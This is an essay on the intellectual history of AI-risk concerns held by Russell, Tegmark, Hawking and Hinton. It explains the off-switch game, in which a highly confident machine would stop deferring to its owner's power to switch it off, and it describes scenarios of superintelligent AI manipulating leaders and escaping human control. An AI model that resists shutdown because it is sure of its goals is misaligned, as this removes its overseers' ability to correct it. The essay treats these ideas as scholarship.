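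The Metro episode came too late to explain Russell's conversion, since he had already given the Dulwich talk. He found a possible solution there, but the idea had a longer history than the story suggests. His 2009 textbook included the dilemma about fixed and changing goals. In 1998 he had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what she is trying to achieve. The early advocates had similar ideas. In 2011 Daniel Dewey, a researcher in their circle, proposed that a machine should assign probabilities to many possible goals instead of having a single one. Russell may not have known of this, and his own work on inverse reinforcement learning is enough to explain his idea.

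In 2016, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan expressed this idea as a mathematical model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the person's preferences, which the researchers represent by a number, θ. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what the person does.

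In one of their examples, a paper clip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She goes first, and can make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paper clips. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two paper clips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paper clips, for a total value of only 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can take this as a sign that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

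With a robot that reads her choices in this way, the totals are:

two paper clips, then 90 more: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

one of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51

So she should make two paper clips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only if θ is below about 0.446. In between, she gives up a little value on her own turn to teach the robot something. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this because it treats her as acting without regard to who is watching.

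The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In Aventine's podcast *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell imagines a machine that has found a way to stop climate change by turning the oceans to acid. The machine would go ahead if it were certain that stopping climate change was its whole objective, but it has a reason to ask first if it knows that people may also care about the oceans.

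As an example with invented numbers, suppose a machine has a plan that its owner would value at 10 if she welcomed it and at −30 if she hated it. The machine can carry out the plan at once, or describe it first and let her switch the machine off. Switching it off is worth 0. The table gives the average value of each choice.

| Machine's confidence that she would welcome the plan | It acts at once | It asks, and she never errs | It asks, and she errs one time in ten |
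|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 80% confidence, the machine does much better by asking, because the owner can stop a harmful plan. At 100%, it gains nothing by asking, and if it calculates that she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better to ignore her. With these numbers, it stops asking once its confidence passes about 96%.

Yudkowsky has pressed this objection. A machine that had learned everything it could about human preferences would no longer have a reason to defer to people, and if it had started with a false picture of those preferences, it could be confident and wrong. Russell holds that the machine's uncertainty is permanent, because people don't have fixed goals for it to finish learning. The table shows that the uncertainty must also be large enough to outweigh the machine's doubts about human judgement, and nobody has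 shown how to guarantee that in a system far more capable than its owner.

### The argument of *Human Compatible*

Russell built *Human Compatible*, the book Bengio read before publication, around this idea. He argues that AI researchers have always called a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell calls this the standard model, and also finds it in control theory, economics and statistics. It worked while machines were weak and stayed in the laboratory. But people can't state everything they care about, and a machine more intelligent than they are will achieve the objective they gave it, even if it isn't what they want. King Midas had the same problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Wiener had seen the problem in 1960, after watching a program learn to play checkers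 far better than the man who wrote it.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that pursue our objectives instead of their own. He lays down three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that being intelligent doesn't imply wanting to dominate. Russell can agree, because his argument requires only a competent machine with a badly chosen goal. He does disagree with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would necessarily pursue human objectives. Such a machine would surely understand what people want, but a machine of the standard kind would only use that knowledge to pursue the goal it already had.

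Russell's evidence from existing systems is weaker. He says social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks have learned to make their users more extreme, because extreme people are easier to predict. In the book he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the later podcast he was more careful, calling the algorithms one explanation among many for recent changes in society. He also concedes in a note in the book that a simple version of such an algorithm might not have this effect.

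### What he took from Bostrom and the others

In his cover endorsement for *Superintelligence*, Russell wrote that Bostrom had made a persuasive case that the future impact of AI was perhaps the most important issue humanity had ever faced. In 2015 he said that no one had shown the problems listed by "Bostrom and others" to be unreal. Both statements show respect for the argument, but in neither does Russell say that Bostrom changed his mind, and he made both after the date he estimates for that change. The wording of the endorsement also closely matches his later description of what he had come to believe by 2013. He may have been praising Bostrom for a conclusion that Russell himself had already reached, or he may have looked back in 2019 and described his earlier belief in words he first used about Bostrom's book.

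In the notes to *Human Compatible*, Russell credits Omohundro with the idea of instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which help with almost any aim. He credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, and cites a 2013 report by Yudkowsky on whether a machine's successive improvements to itself would shrink or grow. But he traces the fear of machines much further back, through Wiener and Turing to an article of 1847. The acknowledgements thank Tegmark and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, among the readers of early drafts. They do not mention Bostrom, but that is only weak evidence that he didn't influence Russell.

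Russell's examples don't settle how far others influenced him either. Bostrom often compares people facing superintelligence to gorillas, whose survival depends on people. Russell made the same comparison to the writer Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview from about 2018, but apes are an obvious example of a species overtaken by a cleverer relative. The paper clips in the 2016 game look more like a reference to the early advocates' best-known example, but by then Russell had been warning about AI for more than two years.

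Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and thanks Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, for funding it generously. The 2016 grant came too late to explain a belief he already held in 2013, but it helps explain how that belief became a research programme, with students and colleagues to work on the mathematics.

### Progress in AI and the story of Rutherford

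Besides the advocates' influence, the obvious explanation for Russell's turn is progress in the technology. Deep learning began to produce dramatic results in speech and image recognition around 2011, two years before his turn. But the results impressed him less than one might expect. He told Ford that they demonstrated ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s. He found it "something of a surprise" that researchers had possessed the tools for decades without using them properly. That could unsettle anyone who had counted on plenty of warning, though Russell doesn't say that it unsettled him.

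When people ask Russell when superintelligent AI will arrive, he usually answers with a story. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read the report in *The Times* at his London hotel the next morning. He then went for a walk and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the problem of releasing atomic energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than twenty-four hours.

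Russell has varied the details. When he spoke to Ford, the interval was about sixteen hours and the speech had annoyed Szilard. In the version he gave to Aventine, a journalist had asked Rutherford whether there was any prospect of success within 25 or 30 years, and Szilard had his idea while crossing the road. These embellishments don't affect the point. A more serious problem is that Szilard knew of no element that would sustain the reaction. Physicists discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938, and the first bomb took until 1945. The story shows that an expert's claim that something will never happen is worth little, but also that twelve years passed between the crucial idea and its use. And people remember it because Rutherford was wrong, whereas they don't tell stories about experts who rejected an idea that still doesn't work.

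Russell uses the story to argue for preparing without a forecast, and his own forecasts were cautious. He told Ford that he expected human-level AI in his children's lifetime. A note in *Human Compatible* puts him and Bostrom among those who expected superhuman AI to take more than 25 years. In 2020 he told Carnegie Council that he had no doubt existing methods would fall short of human intelligence unless researchers solved several major problems, such as how to combine learning with knowledge. Unlike Bengio in 2019, he did not think a long wait was a reason for calm. By 2023, almost ten years after he began warning the public, rapid progress had made him more pessimistic. He told Time that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe.

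Russell did not get the question "What if we succeed?" from the early advocates, because it was already in the first edition of the textbook in 1995. The same profile could suggest otherwise, since it dates his preoccupation with the question to about 2013, when those advocates were well established.

### A verdict on each part of his concern

The early advocates probably helped Russell to accept the control claim. He raised the question himself, reassured his readers in 2003, and by the end of 2009 had replaced the reassurance with an argument that relied partly on Yudkowsky and Omohundro. He may still have been fairly likely to reach this view without them, since he already knew the question and could draw on Good and Minsky. Drafts of the textbook's third edition could settle much of this. If a draft from before 2008 already lacks the reassurance, the advocates contributed little more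 than a few supporting citations. Their influence was greater if the passage changed only after someone sent the authors the two works from 2008.

There is little sign that the advocates affected Russell's beliefs about AI timelines. He expected a long wait both before and after *Superintelligence*, and progress in AI eventually shortened his estimate. His lecture notes from 2010 to 2013 might show whether deep learning had already begun to shorten it.

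The hardest part to explain is why Russell came to give the problem such priority. At the end of 2009 he gave it three and a half pages, and by November 2013 he thought it might be the most important question facing humanity. Deep learning and contact with Bostrom's circle both fall within those years, but no document ties either to the change. His emails about the 2013 panel would be the most useful evidence, because they could show who suggested the subject, who suggested Sandberg, and how long Russell had known him. It also matters when he first saw the manuscript of *Superintelligence*, because if that was after the Dulwich talk, the book played no part in the change.

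Several outside influences probably led Russell to speak out. An art gallery gave him a platform, Human Rights Watch had drawn him into campaigning, and a film gave him and three physicists something to write about. The slides from the 2013 panel would show whether he had warned his colleagues before he tried his ideas on the audience in Dulwich.

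## Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking: the joint article of April 2014

*Transcendence* opened in American cinemas in April 2014. Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind lives on inside a computer and keeps growing more powerful. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek used the film as an occasion to write about real machines, and the title of their Huffington Post article was a pun on the film's. In the version they gave The Independent, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be "our worst mistake in history".

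The four men wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and AI might next bring great wealth and great economic upheaval. Further ahead, they saw no fundamental limit to what machines could do, because no law of physics prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. As Good had realised, a superhuman machine could improve its own design again and again. It might then outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand.

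The only reason the article gives for why such a machine would be hard to control is that it would be much cleverer than its makers. It leaves out the argument about badly chosen goals, which is central for both Bostrom and Russell. It also gives no estimate of when superhuman machines would arrive, and "a few decades" appears only in a joke about aliens who announce that they are on their way. A scientist could therefore sign the article without accepting the full claim about control or having a definite view on timing. He only had to think that superhuman machines were possible, that people might lose control of them, and that too few researchers were working on the problem.

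The four men named the Cambridge centre and the institutes of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark as the exceptions. The following week, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced that they had cited its work, but they had only mentioned its name. The mention shows that they knew of the institute, but not that they had read anything it published. The notes on the writers at the end of the Huffington Post version (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) described Tegmark as an MIT professor and author of *Our Mathematical Universe*, but did not mention that he had just co-founded one of the four institutes.

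They did not learn about the writers' links to the Cambridge centre (CSER) either. Moss (2014) listed three of the four writers on the centre's advisory board on 6 May, more than two weeks after the article appeared, and an undated CSER notice also called them advisers. Neither notice proves that the men had joined by April. But the centre is unlikely to have recruited three of the four in the few weeks after they praised it, so they had probably been in contact with it before they wrote the article.

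### Whose words they were

The Independent put Hawking's name at the start of its headline, and most readers took the warning to be his. MIT News described the article as co-authored by Tegmark and didn't mention Hawking. A reader in Sweden guessed at the time that Tegmark had drafted it, because it resembled something he had already published. That was probably *Life As We Know It*, his essay for the website Edge, which asks a large group of scientists and writers a question each year and in 2013 asked what people should be worried about.

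The table compares the joint article with earlier words by its signatories.

| Joint article, 2014 | Earlier version | Source of the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to compute better than brains | "no physical law precluding particles from being arranged" to do so | Tegmark, 2013 |
| "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers" | "outsmarting all financial markets, out-inventing and out-patenting all human researchers" | Tegmark, 2013 |
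| "as Irving Good realised in 1965" | The late "Irving Good realized in 1965" | Tegmark, 2013 |
| AI may be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity | It may be the best or worst thing to happen to "life as we know it" | Tegmark, 2013 |
| Aliens say they will arrive in a few decades | Aliens say they will land in thirty to fifty years | Russell's Dulwich talk, November 2013 |
| Success would be the biggest event in history, and perhaps the last | The same | Russell's Dulwich talk |

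The first two matches are too close to be chance. The third is a smaller clue, because Good published as I. J. Good and his friends called him Jack. Tegmark had also ended his essay by complaining that people were "curiously complacent", and the Huffington Post version has "complacency" in its title.

Russell's two lines are less certain, because when he described the talk in 2019 he may have remembered the article's jokes as part of it. The passage on autonomous weapons also looks like his, since it mentions Human Rights Watch, which had emailed him about such weapons in 2013.

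Nothing in the article resembles the warning Hawking gave in 2001, when he compared the speed of computers with that of human evolution. He made the same comparison again in December 2014. The likeliest explanation is that Tegmark wrote a draft, Russell added to it, and Hawking and Wilczek approved it with few changes. But this is a guess, since either of them could have made important cuts that left none of his own wording in the text.

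Hawking's signature shows that he was willing to stand behind the article's main point by 19 April 2014, when the Huffington Post published it. It does not show why he believed it, or whether he would have defended every sentence. The four signatures also don't amount to four separate arguments. How much the other three add to Tegmark's depends on how many people he asked. It is impressive if he approached three eminent scientists and all three agreed, but much less so if he approached thirty, and readers of the article couldn't tell from the names which had happened.

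### The doomsday paper of 2005

Tegmark understood this sort of problem well, because he and Bostrom had written a paper about it, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* The paper considers disasters that would destroy Earth or sterilise it permanently. Life here has survived for almost four billion years, but that doesn't by itself show that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have escaped them. Even if the typical region of space suffered such a disaster every 10,000 years, any observers would find that their own planet had escaped so far.

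Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by asking how late Earth formed. Suppose disasters strike a region at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that the region survives for a time t is then

e^(−t/τ)

This favours planets that formed early. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed three billion years after another would be only about 5% (e^(−3)) as likely to survive until it had observers. Almost everyone would therefore live on a planet that formed early. But Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if disasters were common. After allowing for the number of habitable planets that form at each time, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is longer than 1.1 billion years.

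They also applied the result to fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the world. A report Wilczek had co-written on the collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, estimated that cosmic rays would set off such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as the collider would. If the natural rate is below one per billion years, the risk from the collider must be below one in a trillion per year.

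The paper hardly deals with AI. It lists "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race", but alongside asteroids and exploding stars, as something that might arrive from elsewhere. Ball (2005), in *Are you confident about that?*, a column for Nature's news service, also explained that the calculation covered only catastrophes that humanity doesn't cause. Tegmark and Bostrom named nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology as man-made dangers that their limit did not cover. They left out AI, although Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s.

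The paper is still evidence of the people Tegmark associated with. It grew out of a workshop funded by the John Templeton Foundation, and its acknowledgements include Martin Rees, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre. One of its references is Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk, which discusses a badly programmed superintelligence. If Tegmark read the article, he had encountered the control claim by 2005, but Bostrom may have added the reference himself.

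### How Tegmark reached AI

The first clear evidence that Tegmark worried about AI is his 2013 essay, which appeared more than a year before the joint article and also before Russell's talk in Dulwich. He first compares Earth to a spaceship whose careless crew, by his estimate, devote less than a millionth of their resources to avoiding disasters such as asteroid collisions and running out of supplies. Then he asks whether people should mind if more advanced life replaces them. A parent may be proud of a child who is cleverer than she is, he says, but not if the child becomes a mass murderer. He suggests that people could regard intelligent machines as their descendants rather than their conquerors if the change was gradual and the machines kept humanity's most cherished goals.

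The condition about goals is much closer to the early advocates' argument than anything in the joint article is. According to Tegmark, even merging with the machines might not help, because it could feel more like "a hostile corporate takeover".

Tegmark did not claim that any of this would happen soon. He argued that if there was even a 1% chance of a superintelligent machine within our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue. For the United States, that would have been roughly $170 billion a year. A 1% chance does not by itself justify spending 1% of GDP, because the right amount depends on what the money would achieve, and in 2013 there were hardly enough researchers in the field to spend a thousandth of it. But the argument shows that Tegmark thought the stakes were high enough to make even a small probability worth worrying about.

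Tegmark may have reached his view partly on his own. He cites Good, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. A physicist would think of his argument that brains are "a bunch of particles" without help, and also of his hope that intelligent life might spread through the universe. Anthony Aguirre, another cosmologist, remembers coming to the subject in a similar way. He and Tegmark had already founded the Foundational Questions Institute, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said that they and a few others had begun to think about the long-term future and the technologies that would shape it. He said human-level AI was then "clearly decades away", and he found the subject "pleasantly abstract".

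Tegmark's profession explains why he was receptive, but most cosmologists think about the distant future without starting an institute to protect humanity from AI. Something else must explain why he did. He had known Bostrom since at least 2005, and in 2011 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. An early description of the *Future of Life Institute* recommended that talk as an introduction to the ideas behind the new organisation. Tegmark had therefore addressed the early advocates in person before he left them out of his essay.

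The other important figure is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him of the danger in 2009. He later co-founded the Cambridge centre (CSER) and gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. An encyclopedia entry on the Future of Life Institute dates its founding to March 2014, a month before the joint article. When Tallinn spoke at the launch, CSER described him as one of the institute's five founding members. The others were Tegmark, Aguirre, Tegmark's wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a student at Harvard. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the first money. Tallinn had thus helped to found two and fund a third of the four institutes that the joint article presented as pioneers working almost alone, though readers could easily have taken them for four separate groups that had noticed the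 same danger.

Tegmark had already accepted the argument by the time his book *Our Mathematical Universe* came out in January 2014. Its last chapter lists unfriendly superintelligence with accidental nuclear war among the ways humanity might destroy itself. Someone who was at MIRI when he visited on his book tour remembered him saying that he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asking how he could help.

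*Life 3.0*, Tegmark's 2017 book on AI, is of limited help in tracing who influenced him, because by then he had led the institute for three years and knew all the early advocates' arguments. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he tells the story of the institute's founding in the epilogue and describes its aim as "technological stewardship". The title refers to a third stage of life. Bacteria can change their bodies and behaviour only by evolving, people can also learn new behaviour, and a future form of life could redesign its body too. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the book contains little about redesigning hardware and is mainly about a sudden leap in the power of AI, which the early advocates called "foom". Tegmark had taken up their favourite scenario, but he had already cited Good for much the same idea in 2013.

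The early advocates probably sharpened Tegmark's version of the control claim, and may have given it to him. They had nine years to do so, and his concern about whether machines would keep human goals was their main theme. He could have got a vaguer version from Good and Vinge. There is no sign that the advocates made him expect advanced AI sooner, and he didn't need to expect it soon to worry about it. He gave the problem priority in good part because of his own habits of thought. He had calculated the annual risk of a collapse of the vacuum, so he was used to taking small chances of disaster seriously. But without Tallinn's money and experience, he would probably have written an essay and not founded an institute.

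A website's annual question prompted the essay, and a new institute's need for publicity in the spring of 2014 was another reason to speak out. Tegmark has since gone further into the field. The Future of Life Institute's page *Max Tegmark* lists him as the institute's chair and describes research on understanding the inner workings of AI systems and guaranteeing their safety.

### Hawking's warning of 2001

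Hawking's record starts much earlier. According to IT World Canada, *Focus* published its September 2001 interview with him together with an introduction to his next book, *The Universe in a Nutshell*. The interviewer noted that Hawking had mentioned a new species that would one day follow mankind, and asked whether it was more likely to be robots with superior artificial intelligence or genetically engineered people. So the interviewer brought up superior machines, but Hawking himself had raised the subject of a successor.

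Hawking answered that it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to human genes, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, they double twelve times in one human generation, a 4,096-fold improvement. Speed and memory are not intelligence, and Hawking gave *Focus* no reason to think that they would produce it. He did give a reason in the book, where he argued that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits could make computers intelligent too, and that intelligent computers could presumably design better ones. These were two of the main steps in the argument of the joint article, published thirteen years later.

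Hawking's remedy was quite different from that of the early advocates. He wanted to link computers directly to the brain, so that they would strengthen human intelligence instead of opposing it. This part of the quotation, at the end, is missing from the copy that Angelica posted to correct the press, but Molloy (2001) gave the full text in a reply. At least one newspaper, The Independent, had mentioned the link at the time as an alternative to genetic engineering. Hawking imagined two kinds of intelligence in competition and hoped to end it by joining them. He did not ask what goals the computers would have or how to choose them. Kurzweil, who was eager for people to merge with machines, said that the corrected version was closer to his own thinking.

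Molloy replied on behalf of "Extropy", so the exchange apparently took place on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, the group Bostrom had joined in 1996. The first known link between Hawking's fear of AI and the early advocates' circle is therefore that its members read about him.

The early advocates are therefore unlikely to have prompted Hawking's first warning, in 2001. Yudkowsky's institute was a year old and obscure, and Bostrom had yet to publish his article on existential risk. But Hawking could have found the idea in many other places. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that robots and other new technologies might make people extinct, and newspapers around the world had reported it. Hawking's warning reminded a writer at IT World Canada of Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, in which a ship's computer kills its crew. Bostrom very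 probably didn't influence Hawking's view in 2001, but Hawking may not have come up with it on his own.

### From rivalry to anthills

In December 2014 Hawking appeared in London to demonstrate a new communication system that let him write twice as fast. Intel had built it with the British company SwiftKey, whose software learned from his past writing to predict his next word. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply by an AI expert who disagreed with Hawking's prediction, reports that a BBC interviewer asked him how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence. Hawking said that AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster. The Conversation, a website where academics comment on the news, quoted the sentence that made headlines: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

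He warned about AI in answer to a question about his own equipment, not because he had called the interview to do so. A question about mankind's successors had prompted him in the same way in 2001. The rest of what he said that week was also familiar. In *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, the Financial Times quoted him as saying that genetic changes take 18 years while computers double their speed in 18 months, and that there was a risk that "computers develop intelligence and take over". He had used almost exactly these words to correct the press in 2001. He wrote slowly and with great effort, so he probably reused his old answers. Eight months after signing the joint article, he was still explaining the danger mainly in his own way, without mentioning goals.

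Hawking treated AI as one of several great dangers, along with nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. He said that a disaster to planet Earth was "a near certainty in the next 1,000 or 10,000 years". If "near certainty" means 95%, the annual risk is between 0.03% and 0.3%. That is at least 300,000 times the limit that Tegmark and Bostrom had calculated for cosmic accidents, so nearly all the danger he had in mind must have been man-made. His remedy was to settle other planets. That would do little against a superintelligence that could follow people there, and Bostrom would hardly have proposed it as the answer to AI.

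The change came in October 2015, when Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. A teacher asked how to explain the danger to students who had heard about evil robots. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied. He said a superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match human ones. He added the example of the engineer and the anthill, which he or his editors used again in his posthumous book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*.

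This is the early advocates' argument, which differs from the one Hawking had been making since 2001. In his earlier argument, AI was like a rival species that takes over because it is stronger and wants to. Here, the engineer floods the valley to generate electricity and drowns the ants because nobody gave him a reason to care about them. Links between brains and computers might help people against a rival, but would not by themselves help anyone decide what an AI should be told to care about.

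The wording suggests that Tegmark was the source. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an interview apparently from the same year, Tegmark asked the journalist David Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant "just for kicks". Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to suppose he was in charge of a hydroelectric project and there was an anthill in the area to be flooded. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* contains the same example in nearly the same words as Hawking's answer. Many people compare superintelligent machines to humans and people to ants, but two people are unlikely to have independently chosen a hydroelectric dam, a flooded anthill and an engineer without malice, especially if they had already signed an article together.

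Tegmark could instead have borrowed from Hawking, since the interview and the Reddit answers are so close in time. But Tegmark was explaining the danger to journalists on behalf of his institute, and had already supplied much of the wording of the joint article. Hawking's last book, published under his name alone, also repeats the article's lines about financial markets and about weapons that nobody can understand. At least the line about markets goes back to Tegmark's 2013 essay.

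The same book shows that Hawking, or the colleagues and relatives who finished it, did not give up the older picture. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (World Economic Forum, 2018) quotes a passage in which AI might develop "a will of its own, a will that is in conflict with ours". The anthill example is meant to show that a machine can be dangerous without a rebellious will. Someone who had worked out the argument about goals for himself would probably have noticed the tension between the two passages, while someone who had added a good example to an old fear might have missed it.

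Hawking therefore came to his general belief that machines could escape human control independently of the early advocates, and he would almost certainly have held it in 2014 even if none of them had existed. He probably got the argument about misaligned goals from Tegmark, and through Tegmark from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Anyone who wants to check this can start with Hawking's papers, which Cambridge University Library acquired in 2021.

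Hawking was always vague about timing. In 2001 he relied on the growth of computing power, and in December 2014 he spoke of "the not-too-distant future". He does not seem to have been responding to the early advocates or to any particular new machine in either case.

Their influence on the priority he gave AI is harder to judge. He gave one known warning before 2014 and several in the two years after, by which time he was advising the Cambridge centre. In an endorsement that Penguin Random House printed for *Life 3.0*, he called AI "the most important conversation of our time". But another endorser used the same phrase, which suggests that both took it from Tegmark or his publisher.

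The advocates most clearly affected how often and where Hawking spoke about AI. Without Tegmark, he would probably not have written about it in the spring of 2014, although he needed no institute to get into a newspaper, and *Focus* and the BBC would have quoted him on almost anything. The other three signatories would have had a much smaller audience without him.

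## Geoffrey Hinton: what he believed in 2015 and what changed in 2023

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote speech at a conference on AI at the Royal Society in London. At the end of the conference, Khatchadourian found him talking with Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said he expected AI no earlier than 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the atomic bomb technically sweet.

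A little later, Hinton told Khatchadourian, not Bostrom, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Asked whether people could control an AI, he said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He added that a baby can control its mother, but only because biology has wired her to respond.

So Hinton had met Bostrom, and held a simple form of the control claim, eight years before he raised the alarm. It isn't clear where he got the claim. *Superintelligence* had come out the previous year, but Hinton didn't use Bostrom's comparison with gorillas or give a reason why a machine would want control, and he could have held the view for decades. He expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, when he would have been 122, and the view didn't trouble him enough to make him stop his research.

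### A project to save electricity

In *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 Toronto Life profile, Hinton begins the story of his change of mind with how much energy AI uses. According to the magazine, a human brain runs on about 12 watts. One estimate put ChatGPT's consumption at a gigawatt-hour a day, enough for more than 30,000 homes. Hinton wanted to build an AI that worked more like a brain and used far less energy.

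The main obstacle was backpropagation, the learning method he had helped to introduce in the 1980s and which nearly all modern AI uses. After a network of simple units makes a guess, the computer works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, then slightly strengthens or weakens each one to improve the next guess. This requires an exact description of how the network produced its guess. A digital computer has that description because it does precisely what its program specifies.

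In an analog chip, by contrast, the strength of a connection might be the ease with which current flows through a component. The current flow then performs the multiplication using very little energy, but no two components are quite alike, and nobody has an exact description of any of them. Hinton needed a learning method that didn't require an exact description of the hardware, and in November 2022 he proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), a follow-up project, he suggested that its main advantages over backpropagation were that it was a more plausible model of how the brain learns and that it could use very low-power analog hardware.

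OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. The proposal shows that Hinton was still trying to make computers more like brains, but not when he expected machines to overtake people. By his account, the attempt disappointed him because his brain-like systems used less power but worked less well. He began to think about what digital machines gained by using so much more electricity.

### Mortal brains and immortal copies

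Hinton gives the fullest short version of his answer in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a later lecture. Engineers use energy and precise manufacturing to make digital computers follow instructions exactly, so the same model can run on any of them. If one machine breaks, its owner can load the model onto another. An analog system can instead learn to exploit the quirks of its own components, but then its connection strengths would be useless in a chip with different quirks, so its knowledge dies with the hardware. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal.

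A mortal system can pass on what it knows only by teaching a younger one to imitate its outputs, which is slow. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports what Hinton told a conference in May 2023. Hinton said that if he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, getting anyone else to understand it would be a "long, painful process", whereas when one copy of a digital model learns something, all the others know it.

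The copies share what they learn by averaging the changes in their connection strengths. If one copy reads legal texts and an identical copy reads medical texts, training on the legal texts might strengthen one connection by 0.04 and leave a second unchanged, while training on the medical texts might strengthen the second by 0.06 and leave the first unchanged. After averaging, both copies strengthen the first connection by 0.02 and the second by 0.03. They are identical again, and each has learned something from texts that only the other has read. Thousands of copies can do the same with thousands of sets of data. People can't share knowledge this way, because the connections in one person's brain don't match up one to one with those in another's.

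This is far faster than talking, as a rough calculation shows. In May 2023 Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas, of the American broadcaster PBS, that digital systems had about a trillion connections. If each change takes up 16 bits, a copy sends 16 trillion bits every time the copies pool what they have learned. If a person speaks 150 words a minute and each word carries 10 bits of information, the speaker sends 25 bits a second and would need about 20,000 years to send as much. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since most of the 16 trillion bits may be noise or repetition, whereas a good teacher says what the pupil needs to hear. But even if only one bit in a million were useful, the speaker would have to talk for a week without stopping, and the copies pool their changes many times during training.

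The last step in Hinton's argument compares how brains and models learn. He told PBS that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and uses 30 watts, while training a model uses about a megawatt, enough to run 33,000 brains. Yet the model has a hundredth as many connections and, as he told the conference, holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. If so, each of its connections holds about 100,000 times as much as one in the brain. Nobody has a unit for measuring knowledge, so the thousand is an impression. Hinton still took the contrast to suggest that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. He had believed for fifty years that the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future, but he told Toronto Life, "I suddenly decided I was wrong."

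### Objections to the argument

A model can know more than anyone without being better at learning, because it has had far more to learn from. Someone who read 30,000 words a day would need about 90,000 years to get through a trillion words, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Hinton compared only how much is learned per connection, which favors backpropagation, and left out that the brain learns more from each sentence. This weakens his claim about the learning algorithm more than his conclusion, since thousands of copies of a model can make up for slow learning by reading more. That works only while there is more to read, or some other experience to learn from.

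Comparing the machines with one person also favours the machines. People pool their knowledge by dividing up work and writing things down, so the fair comparison for thousands of copies is a university or a civilisation. A hospital's staff together know far more medicine than any one of its doctors. Hinton could answer that every copy of a model can draw on all the pooled knowledge at once, which no doctor can do. He told PBS to imagine a family doctor who had seen a few hundred million patients, though he meant it as an example of the good AI could do.

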